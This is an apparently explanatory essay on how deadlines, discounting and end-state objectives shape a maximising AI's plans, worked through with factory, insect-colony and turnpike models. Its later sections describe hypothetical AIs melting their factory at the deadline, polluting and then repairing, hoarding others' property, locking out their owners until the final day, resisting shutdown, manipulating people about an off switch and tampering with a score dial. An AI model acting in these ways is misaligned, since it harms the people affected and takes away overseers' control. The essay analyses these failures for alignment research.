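# How deadlines, discounting and end-state goals change what a maximising AI does

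## What it means for an AI's objective to include time

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where the AI is far more capable than any human. He chose an arbitrary goal to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and that well-meaning programmers could give a very powerful one the wrong goal by mistake. In the 2003 version, the AI resists every attempt to change its goal, and turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI starts out managing production in a factory, then converts the earth and later large parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

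The instruction doesn't settle whether the AI should end up with factories, as in the first version, or paperclips, as in the second, because it leaves open when paperclips count. A factory that opens on Saturday is of little use to an AI that has to show its results on Friday, but very useful to one with a billion years left. The instruction also doesn't specify whether a paperclip that rusts away after a year still counts, or whether only the paperclips that exist on a particular day do. A later paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), mentions an AI that maximises the "total number of paperclips in its future lightcone", the whole region of space and time that its actions could ever reach. That wording fixes the timing by counting every paperclip from now on, however far away.

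### States, histories and rewards

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) surveys how computer scientists model step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, and sets out the standard vocabulary of planning theory. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. For a paperclip factory, it might list the machines, the stock of wire and the paperclips in the warehouse. Modellers usually want the state to contain everything about the past that affects what can happen next. A *history* is the sequence of states and actions from the start up to some later point.

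An *objective* is the rule that gives each history a score, which the AI tries to maximise. When the AI cannot predict which history its actions will produce, it picks the course of action with the highest average score, weighting each possible history by its probability. The rule could take any form, but modellers nearly always add up *rewards*, which are numbers attached to single steps. A negative reward works as a penalty. For the paperclip maximiser, the obvious reward is the number of paperclips made in a given year.

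Requiring an objective to be a sum of rewards limits the goals it can express, particularly goals that involve time. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot that should have the workplace tidy as soon as possible after nine tomorrow morning. If the state includes only where the robot is and how tidy the room is, no reward attached to states can express that goal, because nothing in the state distinguishes eight o'clock from ten. Adding the time to the state lets the model express deadlines, but also makes it larger and clumsier.

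An AI's objective doesn't have to mention machines, electricity or staying switched on for the AI to pursue them. They can be *instrumental goals*, which an AI pursues because they help it to achieve something else. Bostrom's human example is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do but which averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else a person wants. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many different final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He includes survival because an agent that is still around later can act to bring its goal about, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. But the argument assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and the strength of that reason presumably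 depends on how far the goal extends.

### Four objectives

The first year is year 0. Let $r_t$ be the number of paperclips the factory makes in year $t$, let $s_t$ be the state of the world at the start of that year, and let $V$ be the score.

A *period-total objective* adds up everything made between the start and a deadline, $T$ years away:

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

If an AI's objective is to maximise the number of paperclips made before a fixed date, a paperclip made on the first morning counts as much as one made in the last minute, and any made after the deadline count for nothing. The time remaining shrinks as the years pass. An objective that always counted paperclips made within the next year would be different, because the deadline would always be a year away.

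An *end-state objective* scores only the condition of the world at one final date:

$$V = F(s_T)$$

$F$ can be any way of scoring a state. In the paperclip case, it might be the number of paperclips that exist at that moment, whoever made them and whenever. The formula does not include yearly output. The two rules are still closely related, since each uses one part of the general formula that Boutilier and colleagues give for problems with a fixed end. That formula contains a sum of rewards along the way and a separate reward for the last state. A period-total objective keeps the sum, and an end-state objective keeps the reward for the last state. Control engineers, who usually minimise costs where AI researchers maximise rewards, call these parts the running cost and the endpoint cost.

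A *discounted objective* has no deadline, but a result counts for less the later it comes:

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The *discount factor*, $\gamma$ (gamma), is the weight of a result one step from now relative to the same result now. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, $\gamma$ is 1/1.02, or about 0.98 per year. A paperclip made ten years from now has 82 percent of the weight of one made today, and one made a century from now has 14 percent. The weight never reaches zero, but the sum of weighted output over an infinite future is finite as long as yearly output stays below some ceiling, which is a large part of why modellers like discounting.

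An *unbounded objective* drops the discount as well, and sets no amount that counts as enough (a target of a million paperclips would be such an amount):

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t$$

The total over all time is probably the most natural reading of "as many paperclips as possible". But that total may grow without limit, and then, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, any plan can look arbitrarily good if it runs for long enough. A factory that makes one paperclip a year for ever and a factory that makes a million a year for ever both have an infinite total, so ranking them requires a further rule.

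The office robot example shows how much the score for a single history can depend on the rule. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 in every state where no mail is waiting or being carried, ignoring any penalties for its actions. Boutilier and colleagues work through a history with six states: the mailroom is empty, mail arrives, the robot picks it up, moves to the hallway, moves to the office and hands the mail over. Only the first and last states earn a reward, so the period total is 20. An end-state objective that counts only the sixth state gives 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward shrinks to 5.9 because it comes five steps after the first, so the score is 15.9. Under the unbounded rule, the robot has 20 so far, and every further state without undelivered mail adds another 10.

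### Two meanings of "final state"

"Final state" can mean either the state of the world on a named date or the state the world ends up in permanently. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because they are the same in the most familiar examples. The final position in a chess game, for instance, is both the position after the last move and the position that stays on the board.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards, which no real computer could run in full. To fit board games into the theory, Hutter gives the agent a single reward, at the end, for the final position. Real games vary in length, so he makes them all end in the same round by fixing the number of rounds in advance and padding shorter games with dummy moves. If a game finishes early, its position stays the same until the last round.

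An objective that scores the world on a fixed date does not count anything that happens afterwards. Suppose an AI is scored on the number of paperclips in existence on 1 January 2100. If it fills warehouses with paperclips by that morning and they all burn down on 2 January, the fire does not lower its score. If the objective instead scored the lasting condition of the world, those paperclips would count for nothing, and a heap that first appeared in the year 3000 and then never changed would count in full.

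In planning theory, a condition of the second kind is called an *absorbing state*, which the world never leaves after entering it. Boutilier and colleagues describe a common type of problem in which the agent tries to reach a goal, and reaching it puts the system into an absorbing state with no further rewards or costs. The number of steps needed isn't known beforehand, so the problem has no fixed deadline, although in practice the agent will stop after some finite number of steps. Some histories never settle, such as that of a factory that expands for ever, so they have no final condition to score.

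The term "end-state objective" refers only to an objective about the state of the world at a set date. An objective about the world's permanent condition has no cut-off date, and in that respect is more like an unbounded objective than one with a deadline.

### Horizon, foresight and running time

An objective's *horizon* is the span of future time over which results count towards it. The horizon is often confused with how far ahead the AI can plan and with how long the AI runs.

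How far ahead an AI can plan is separate from how far ahead its objective extends. A chess program may be able to look only ten moves ahead, but its objective is still the result of the game, which depends on later moves too. Limited planning ability may be hard to distinguish from a short horizon by observing behaviour, since in both cases the AI neglects the distant future. If its planning improved, an AI with a long-horizon objective would begin to take more of the future into account, while one with a short horizon would behave much the same as before.

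An AI can run for a longer or shorter time than the horizon of its objective. It could run for one hour with an objective that scores the state of a forest in 2100, so everything it achieves would come after it has stopped. Another AI might forecast tomorrow's weather every day for decades, with an objective that each day covers only the next forecast. Hutter describes a similar agent that predicts the next digit in a sequence. It can keep predicting indefinitely and loses nothing by maximising only the next reward, because each reward depends on the current prediction and not on earlier ones.

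The confusion between horizon and running time has an understandable origin in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The reward is a signal that the agent receives, so an agent that has stopped running receives nothing. When the agent's lifetime is a known number of steps, Hutter therefore uses that number as the horizon. He adds that designers usually do not know it, since how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its outputs are. If the agent survives each step with probability $\gamma$, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ accounts for the chance that it has stopped, and this gives the discounted objective again. Boutilier and colleagues make the same point about a robot that might break down at any moment.

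The discounted formula can mean either that later results matter less, or that they matter just as much but the agent might not be there to collect them. Both interpretations give the same numbers for an agent that maximises a reward signal. They give different numbers for a paperclip maximiser, because paperclips still count after someone switches the AI off, and a factory it leaves running can go on making them.

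Evaluators such as METR use "time horizon" in yet another sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed with a given reliability.

### The question for the factory model

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in his theory, and he could not find an entirely satisfactory way to remove it. A fixed lifetime requires choosing its length, and even discounting requires a choice because, as he puts it, "Every damping introduces a time scale". With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, that scale is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 51 years for a 2 percent annual discount. He thought the choice might matter little as long as the horizon is long enough, or might be a central topic for planning in any AI system.

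*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on catastrophic failures in Bostrom's 2014 book, discusses what he calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI puts most of the available resources into the means of pursuing its goal, at humanity's expense. The guide suggests that short time horizons should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable compared with direct work on the task. That sounds right, but the guide does not say how short the horizon must be, or whether a deadline, a final date and a discount all have the same effect. A model of a factory whose machines can either build more machines or make paperclips is simple enough to show exactly when the AI switches from building machines to making paperclips under each of the four objectives, and whether there is one under which it never switches.

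## Counting output up to a deadline compared with judging the final date

In the factory model, each machine either builds more machines or makes one paperclip a year. The factory starts with one machine and no paperclips, 50 years before the deadline. Machines never wear out, wire and floor space never run short, and a machine can switch jobs instantly. If every machine builds, their number grows by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, so there are $e^{0.1t}$ machines after $t$ years. That gives 2.7 machines after 10 years and 148 after 50 (the model allows fractions of a machine).

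### The best plan for a period total

An AI with a period-total objective scores one point for every paperclip made before year 50. If it makes paperclips from the first day, its single machine turns out 50 of them. If it only ever builds, it finishes with 148 machines and a score of zero. It could also build for a while and then switch every machine to paperclips with $x$ years left, which gives

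$$P(x) = e^{0.1(50-x)} \times x$$

The first factor is the number of machines at the switching time, and the second is the number of paperclips each machine makes after that.

| Years left at the switching time | Machines | Paperclips by year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 30 | 7.4 | 222 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 402 |
| 15 | 33.1 | 497 |
| 10 | 54.6 | 546 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 450 |
| 1 | 134.3 | 134 |

The best time to switch from building machines to making paperclips is year 40, with 10 years left. If a machine spends a week building instead of making paperclips when $x$ years remain, the factory loses 1/52 of a paperclip and gains 0.1/52 of a machine, which will make $0.1x/52$ paperclips by the deadline. The gain is larger than the loss when $0.1x$ is more than 1, so building yields more paperclips while more than 10 years remain. For any growth rate $g$, the paperclip-making phase lasts $1/g$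 years. It would last 5 years at 20 percent growth and 50 years at 2 percent, so at 2 percent the AI would make paperclips from the start.

The table covers only plans with a single switch, but an AI can't do better by splitting its machines between the two jobs or switching back and forth. The proof uses what economists call a *shadow price*, the amount that one extra unit of something would add to the final score. With $x$ years left, the shadow price of a machine is $x$ paperclips in the last 10 years and $10e^{0.1(x-10)}$ before that, when the machine first makes more machines. The value of the factory at any moment is the number of paperclips made so far plus the number of machines times their shadow price. This value starts at 546, the shadow price of the factory's one machine. The best plan keeps it at 546, and no other use of the machines can raise it. At the deadline the shadow price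 is zero, so the value is just the number of paperclips, and no plan can end with more than 546.

If the deadline is 100 years away, the AI builds machines for 90 years and then makes about 81,000 paperclips in the last 10. The extra 50 years all go into building. In year 89, the factory would have more than 7,000 machines and would have made no paperclips, even though the AI's only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible by the deadline.

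This is a standard problem in optimal control, the mathematics of how best to steer a system over time. Bourdin and Trélat (2015), in *Optimal sampled-data control, and generalizations on time scales*, call it a "very well-known application" of Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that any best plan must satisfy. Their factory can reinvest any fraction of its output over 12 months. The best plan is to reinvest everything for 11 months and consume everything in the twelfth, for a total of $e^{11}$, or about 59,874, times the initial monthly output. Their factory grows as much in a month as the paperclip factory does in 10 years, so their last month corresponds to the paperclip factory's last decade. Tauchnitz (2025), in *Steuerungsprobleme mit freiem rechten Endpunkt*, a German monograph on control problems with no required final state, gets the same answer for an economy that divides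 its capital between investment and consumption.

Bourdin and Trélat were mainly interested in a decision-maker who can change course only at set times. If the factory can revise its plan only every three months, it should reinvest everything for the first nine months and 45 percent for the last three, and the total falls to about 28,300. If it has to pick one fraction for the whole year, the best is 91 percent, and the total is 5,467. So a factory that does both jobs at once may have the same objective as one that switches abruptly, but be able to revise its plan less often.

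### Counting paperclips on the final date

Suppose instead that the AI has an end-state objective: its score is the number of paperclips that exist at the end of year 50. If paperclips last for ever and the factory is their only source, that number equals the number made by then. Each history then gets the same score under both objectives, so the AI follows the same plan under either.

They come apart if paperclips rust. Let 5 percent of the existing stock rust away each year, again continuously. A paperclip made 10 years before the end then has only a 61 percent chance of lasting until the count. The period-total AI has already scored its point when the paperclip leaves the machine, so it keeps its old plan, makes 546 and has about 430 left at the end. The end-state AI wants fresher paperclips. If it switches with $x$ years left, the final stock is

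$$e^{0.1(50-x)} \times \frac{1-e^{-0.05x}}{0.05}$$

The final number of paperclips is largest when production starts $x = \ln(1.5)/0.05$, or 8.1, years before the end. The AI builds for nearly two years longer than under the old plan and ends with 440 paperclips, only about 2 percent more. Faster rusting makes more difference. At 50 percent a year, production would start 3.6 years before the end.

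The AI's owner might want to use the paperclips during the 50 years, and so give the AI a point for each year that each paperclip exists. The score is still a sum over the period, but early paperclips now add more to it than late ones, so the AI starts production 20 years before the end. It makes only 402 paperclips but scores 4,017 points, against 2,730 for the plan that makes 546. Tauchnitz solves the same problem for an economy with two sectors. Investment goods can enlarge either the investment sector or the consumption sector, and an enlarged consumption sector keeps producing until the end, much as a paperclip keeps adding points. The switch to enlarging the consumption sector comes twice as long before the deadline as the switch in his simpler model.

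All these switching times follow from one rule. Let $w(x)$ be the number of points that a paperclip earns if the factory makes it $x$ years before the end. The AI should keep building as long as

$$g \int_0^x w(y)\,dy > w(x)$$

The left side is the score that a little more building would add through later production, and the right side is the score that the same effort would add if it went into making paperclips now. If every paperclip scores one point, $w(x)=1$ and the two sides are equal with 10 years left. If paperclips rust, $w(x)=e^{-0.05x}$ and the sides are equal with 8.1 years left. If a paperclip scores a point for each year it exists, $w(x)=x$ and they are equal with 20 years left. How a paperclip's score depends on when the factory makes it therefore matters more than whether the AI counts output over a period or judges a single date.

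### Melting the factory at the deadline

After year 50, a machine adds nothing to the score under either objective. So far that has done no harm, because the AI simply leaves the machines standing. But machines contain metal. Suppose the AI can instantly melt each one into $k$ paperclips, and that these count like any others. It will then melt the entire factory just before the deadline, and its score is

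$$e^{0.1(50-x)} \times (x+k)$$

which is largest when production starts $10-k$ years before the end.

| Paperclips per melted machine ($k$) | Years of production | Machines melted | Total paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 546 |
| 1 | 9 | 60 | 603 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 815 |
| 10 | 0 | 148 | 1,484 |

If $k$ is 10 or more, the AI never makes a paperclip in the ordinary way. It builds machines for 50 years and melts everything on the last day. Low values of $k$ may be more worrying, because the destruction then gains so little. If melting 10 machines yields one paperclip, the AI would wreck a factory of 55 machines for five or six paperclips, though the factory could have made 55 a year for its next owner.

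Economic models often include a term for what remains at the end of the plan, which Tauchnitz says is usually called *scrap value*, or *salvage value* if parts of a machine are reusable. Bourdin and Trélat show that a score for the final state changes the end condition on the shadow price but not the equations that govern the price at earlier times. With such a term, a machine in the factory is worth $k$ paperclips at the deadline instead of nothing. Its value is one paperclip higher for each year before the deadline, so it reaches 10, the level at which building becomes worthwhile, $10-k$ years before the deadline.

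A designer could use the same term to protect the factory, by crediting the AI with $v$ paperclips for every machine still working at the deadline. The AI would then melt the machines only if $k$ were greater than $v$. But $v$ has to stay below 10, or the AI will keep building until the deadline and make no paperclips. The credit also protects only the things the designer thought to list, so an AI credited for machines might still sell the factory's roof.

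Liquidation can also happen through neglect. In Tauchnitz's model of an advertising campaign, the best level of spending falls steadily to zero by the end of the planning period if later sales don't count, but is still above zero on the last day if they do.

*Elements of Optimal Control Theory*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a company that fishes for one year in a lake that starts with 150,000 fish. The company earns a dollar per fish and pays a dollar per boat-day, and an environmental agency limits it to 5,000 boat-days. The most profitable plan is to fish at the maximum rate all year, since a fish left in the lake at the end earns nothing. The agency's limit keeps the fall in the stock to about 3 percent. Without the limit, the company would leave about 100,000 fish, and only because a boat-day brings in less than a dollar's worth of fish when the stock is below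 that level. If each fish left at the end of the year were worth 35 cents to the company, it would not fish at all, since a caught fish earns less than that after costs.

### Insect colonies and uncertain deadlines

Many wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees live in colonies that last one season. Workers gather food and raise the young, which become either more workers or reproductives (males and new queens). Only the young queens survive the winter and found colonies the next year. The number of reproductives at the end of the season is therefore a kind of end-state objective, though it comes from natural selection and not from any planning by the insects. Workers correspond to machines and reproductives to paperclips.

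Macevicz and Oster published the classic model of this trade-off in 1976. In the version in *Elements of Optimal Control Theory*, the workers can add to their own number at a rate $b$, and they die at a rate $\mu$. The best schedule is to raise only workers at first and then only reproductives, and the second phase lasts

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{b}{b-\mu}$$

As the death rate approaches zero, this approaches $1/b$, the result for the factory. If 5 percent of the paperclip factory's machines wore out each year, production would have to start 13.9 years before the end instead of 10, because a new machine might not last until the deadline. Rust on the paperclips has the opposite effect and delays production. The wear on the machines would also reduce the total from 546 to about 61.

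According to the course notes, real colonies follow this schedule closely and switch at nearly the best time. But *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel, Strohm and colleagues, 2007) reports that colonies in a number of species change over gradually, raising both workers and reproductives for a while. Biologists usually explained this as a way of spreading risk, since a colony cannot know when the season will end.

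Mitesser and colleagues tested that explanation by letting the length of the season vary in the 1976 model. They scored each schedule by the geometric mean of its results over many years. Because this mean multiplies the yearly results together, one year with no reproductives makes it zero, so it is the right measure for a lineage that a single bad year can end. As the season became less predictable, the best time to switch came earlier. But the switch stayed abrupt until the variation was extreme, because the last phase already protects against a season that ends early. A colony that has been raising only reproductives for a while will have produced some by then.

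They then used figures for a sweat bee, *Lasioglossum malachurum*, near Würzburg in Germany. Its season has about 50 foraging days, with a standard deviation of about five days, which they estimated from weather and plant records. Depending on the shape of the distribution, the model predicted either an abrupt switch or a transition of less than five days. The colonies took about 11 days, so uncertainty about the season probably doesn't explain the gradual change in this species.

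The result about early switching does not carry over to an AI that maximises its average score. Suppose the factory's deadline is equally likely to fall in year 40 or year 60, and the AI learns which only when year 40 arrives. A factory run on the insects' measure would start making paperclips in about year 34. It would end up with 178 if the early deadline applied. If the late one applied, it would go back to building until year 50 and end up with about 1,002. An AI that maximises the average would keep building until year 50. It would end up with nothing under the early deadline and 1,484 under the late one, for an average of 742, compared with 590 for the other plan. Uncertainty makes this AI wait longer before making paperclips, despite an even chance of making none, because most of the paperclips come from cases where the deadline is late.

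A better explanation for the sweat bees may be that large colonies are less efficient. Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke (2009), in *Workers, sexuals, or both?*, reanalysed the 1976 model and showed that a mixed phase becomes the best schedule if, as the colony grows, workers' efficiency falls steeply enough or their death rate rises. A limit on how many eggs the queen can lay has a similar effect.

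### How far back the ending reaches

A factory with limited room also has a mixed phase. Suppose machines wear out at 5 percent a year and the site has space for only ten of them. With a deadline 200 years away, a period-total AI spends the first 46 years filling the site, then keeps the number of machines at ten for 140 years. During that time, half of the factory's effort goes into replacing worn-out machines, and the other half produces five paperclips a year. In the last 14 years, the AI stops replacing machines and makes only paperclips. With a deadline 1,000 years away, the opening and closing phases would be the same length, and the middle would last 940 years. If the AI could melt each machine into four paperclips at the end, the closing phase would shrink to about nine years and the opening phase would stay the same.

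Economists call this pattern a *turnpike*, after the American word for a toll motorway. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name to a book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, who wrote that the fastest path of economic growth "is exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads." A driver on a long trip gets onto the motorway early and stays on it until close to the destination, wherever that is, though on a short trip the motorway may not be worth the detour.

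Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for systems that respond linearly to control and have costs that rise with the square of the distance from some desired condition. Let $d_0$ be the distance of the starting state from the best steady state, and $d_1$ the distance of the required final state from it. Then at any time $t$ before a sufficiently distant deadline $T$, the best plan's distance from the steady state is at most

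$$C\,(d_0+d_1)\left(e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}\right)$$

The constants $C$ and $\nu$ (nu) depend on the system but not on the deadline, the start or the end. The first exponential describes how the influence of the start fades over time, and the second describes how the influence of the end fades back from the deadline. If $\nu$ were 0.1 per year and the deadline 200 years away, the last bracket would be about 0.00009 at the halfway point. The factory model has no squared costs, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the factory with ten places shows the same behaviour.

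When nothing limits growth, the turnpike is a path of steady growth. Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, proved that under certain conditions, every best plan judged only by its final state stays close to the path of fastest balanced growth, except for a number of periods that does not increase with the length of the plan. In the original factory, with unlimited room and no wear, the AI switches from building machines to making paperclips 10 years before the end if paperclips last, 8.1 years before if they rust, 20 years before if each year of existence counts, and less than 10 years before if it can melt the machines. Over 1,000 years, all of these AIs would only build machines for the first 980. During that time, an observer could not tell which objective each AI had, or whether it would leave the factory standing.

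According to *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021), a plan can leave the turnpike either because a rule requires a particular final state or because leaving improves the total. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes an economy with a required final stock of capital. The longer the planning period, the more closely the best path resembles the one for an endless future. But *The turnpike property and the long-time behavior of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation* (2020) notes that there is always a last stretch away from the turnpike when there is a deadline, however distant, and none when there is no deadline. Moving the factory's deadline from year 50 to year 5000 would therefore postpone the melting but not prevent it.

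Some systems have no turnpike, or have more than one. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) covers a class of problems in which different starting points can lead to different steady states, and sometimes no steady state attracts all the best plans. Radner's theorem also assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles the output. Tauchnitz works out an example with diminishing returns. If quadrupling the paperclip factory's machines only doubled its output of either machines or paperclips, an AI with a 50-year deadline would build machines for 15 years and make paperclips for 35. With a 100-year deadline, it would build for 40 years and make paperclips for 60. A later deadline then lengthens the production phase, and the end of the plan affects what the AI does for more than half of the period.

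## Why an end-state objective ignores what happens on the way

An AI that melts its factory at the deadline does so because nothing afterwards affects its score. Under an end-state objective, earlier events don't count either, except through their effects on the final state. Two histories that end in the same state, $s_T$, get the same score, $F(s_T)$, even if one of them included 40 years of damage.

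### Damage, repair and remade paperclips

Suppose that building machines produces toxic waste and making paperclips doesn't. If the factory dumps the waste in a river, the number of machines grows by 10 percent a year as before. If it treats the waste first, growth falls to 8 percent. The river is clean again within five years once the dumping stops. The designer wants a clean river, so the AI's score is the number of paperclips at the end of year 50, minus a million if the river is dirty then.

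The AI dumps waste for 40 years, then makes 546 paperclips in the last ten while the river recovers. Treating the waste would have given it 251. Raising the penalty to a billion would change nothing, because the AI never incurs it. A penalty of just eight paperclips for each year of dumping would work, because a plan that dumps waste throughout the building phase would then score at most 232, less than the 251 from treating it. But that penalty is summed over the whole period, and an end-state objective scores only the final state.

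An end-state objective can still penalise permanent damage. If the waste wipes out a species of fish, the fish are still missing in year 50, and the AI loses points provided $F$ includes them. But an illness that the waste caused in year 20 may leave no trace in year 50 if everyone had recovered by year 30.

A period-total objective has a different loophole. Suppose there is only enough wire for 100 paperclips, but a machine can melt and remake an old paperclip as easily as it makes a new one. An AI that scores a point for every paperclip made keeps to its old plan and still scores 546, although at least 446 of those points come from remakes and no more than 100 paperclips exist at the end. An AI with an end-state objective gains nothing by remaking paperclips, because remaking one doesn't change how many exist.

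The designer could close the loophole by deducting a point for every paperclip melted. If $n_t$ is the number of paperclips in existence at the start of year $t$, the reward for that year becomes the change in $n$, and the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(n_{t+1}-n_t) = n_T - n_0$$

Everything between the first and last states cancels out, so the objective is now an end-state objective. The same happens if the designer subtracts reward for each unit of pollution the AI adds to the river and restores it for each unit the AI removes. If the designer only penalised polluting, the AI would have no reason to clean up, and if the designer only rewarded cleaning, it would pollute the river in order to clean it. So the cancellation that stops the AI from gaining reward by remaking paperclips also leaves it with no net penalty for damage it later repairs.

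Counting what exists on a date also gives the AI a reason to hoard. Suppose the people of the nearby town own 600 paperclips. If $F$ is the number of paperclips in the factory's warehouse, taking these on the last day adds more to the score than 50 years of manufacturing, and the AI could give them all back the next morning. Under a period-total objective, the town's paperclips would be useful to the AI only as wire. If $F$ instead counts every paperclip in the world, moving them to the warehouse adds nothing directly. But people lose paperclips and throw them away, so the AI would still rather lock them up, and it has no reason to deliver any to customers before the count. The designer could count only paperclips that the AI made, but then the state has to include who made each one, which is a fact about the past.

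### Remaining in control

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about human control over AI in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). A *corrigible* AI lets people shut it off or change its goals. It doesn't disable its off switch, and it repairs the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't press the switch or talk anyone into pressing it. Byrnes suspects that corrigibility fundamentally conflicts with preferences purely about future states. Such preferences judge a plan only by how the world is after the plan is over, and usually long after.

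Byrnes contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI can achieve the second by taking power away from people now and giving it back much later. In the factory, it could lock the owners out in year 1 and give back control on the last afternoon of year 50. A bonus for having the owners in charge on the final date would not discourage this, however large it was. Telling the AI to bring about whatever final state the owners would prefer might not help either. Byrnes warns that such an AI might resist shutdown, kill its overseer and take apart their brain to find out what final state they wanted, and then bring that state about.

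Byrnes proposes an AI that scores each plan separately on how well it fits two ideas, that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and that humans will remain in control. It then picks a plan that scores well on both. The second idea covers what happens during the plan as well as afterwards, like the ordinary human idea of going to a football game. Byrnes thinks an AI could learn such ideas from books and videos, much as people do. He admits that what the AI would do in strange situations where the ideas break down is a hard, open question.

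Some critics doubted that wanting humans to remain in control is a different sort of preference. One described it, in later comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, as a preference that humans are in control at every future moment. Byrnes had already agreed that caring about the world in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD would count as a preference purely about future states, as long as moments during the plan play little part. Much of this disagreement is about what "future" means. Control at every moment is easy to write as a sum of yearly rewards, but a score for the final state alone can't express it unless that state contains a record of who was in control earlier.

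Another commenter on Byrnes's post made a more damaging objection, that even a preference about the whole history can miss what people want from an off switch. They want an AI that would turn off if they pressed the switch, even in the many histories where they never press it. An AI that only prefers histories in which pressing the switch and turning off go together has a reason to manipulate people into pressing it or leaving it alone. Byrnes replied that a history in which the AI manipulates people should get a low score, and that his idea would involve cause and effect and what would have happened otherwise. That seems right, but it means that scoring the course of events is not enough to make an AI corrigible. The same commenter pointed to a result by the AI researcher Alex Turner that preferences over histories can lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states.

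One critic suggested that a very capable AI trying hard to score well would look for plans that fool whatever part of it recognises corrigible behaviour. Byrnes answered with an imaginary activist, Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. The idea of saving it is in her own head, so she would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had succeeded. But he conceded that Sally and a colleague might disagree about whether a perfect computer simulation of a razed rainforest counts as saving it, and an AI could disagree with its designers in the same way.

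In the later comments, a critic asked Byrnes to write the proposal as mathematics and try it in a toy world. The critic expected that if the AI multiplied a score for its task by a score for human control, the highest-scoring plans would include some that nobody wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worked on corrigibility in the 2010s, had tried to find a precise version and failed. Byrnes said that nobody knows how to formalise the idea. He explained that he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to offer a finished plan. He also said he was somewhat more sceptical of it than he had been two years earlier, in 2023.

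He was more confident that an AI with mixed preferences could still be useful, because people care about more than future states and still invented rocket engines. He accepted that an AI that cares only about future paperclips would make more of them than one with mixed preferences, just as the factory makes more when it can dump its waste. He also argued that an AI that cares about human control would not plan to rewrite itself to stop caring, because such a plan would score poorly on human control, although it might do so by accident. His 2025 follow-up, *Foom and doom 2*, discusses what he calls the Internal Competition Argument, that an AI with mixed preferences would end up with purely future-directed ones as it reflected on them. If that is right, an AI given a preference about the course of events may not keep it.

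### Putting the past into the state

The line between end-state objectives and other objectives depends on what the state includes. Let $c_t$ be a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the factory makes a paperclip:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + r_t, \qquad c_0 = 0$$

If the state includes the counter, the end-state objective $F(s_T) = c_T$ gives every history the same score as a period-total objective. An AI with this objective would remake the same wire over and over, because the counter never goes down. With a counter for years of dumping, an end-state objective could likewise penalise the AI for the river's 40 bad years. If the state included a complete log of the history so far, an end-state objective could reproduce any rule for scoring histories up to the final date.

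This always works mathematically, but it is less reliable if the counter is a physical device. An AI whose score is the number on a dial in the factory could turn the dial by hand and never make a paperclip. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the world is full of records, and that nobody could secretly falsify all of them consistently. That would protect an objective that somehow drew on all of them, but an AI scored on one dial needs to tamper with only that dial. According to Byrnes, an AI that can hack the log will do so, and will behave like any other AI that pursues a future state. At the other extreme, where the log is perfect and nobody can alter it, he thinks it is more helpful to say that the AI has preferences about histories, and that its designers used the log to give it those preferences.

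Without a log, the past may be impossible to recover. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. In the final year, nothing may remain to show whether anyone read it in year 400, and any records could be false. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact position and motion of every particle today would in principle reveal the entire past. Ngo sets this aside because he thinks expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on these low-level details. Byrnes calls it a technicality, since it would turn a preference for telling the truth now into an "unfathomably complicated preference" about where atoms are in 2050.

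### What coherence arguments assume

What the state includes also matters in a long-running debate about whether very capable AIs must pursue goals. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent with preferences about future states should act as if it were maximising some numerical score, because otherwise it will waste resources by its own standards. Ngo discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. A traveller who cares only about which city they are in has spent $150 to end up where they began, but one who likes round trips got what they paid for. Like melting and remaking a paperclip, the trip achieves something only if the objective counts more than the end state.

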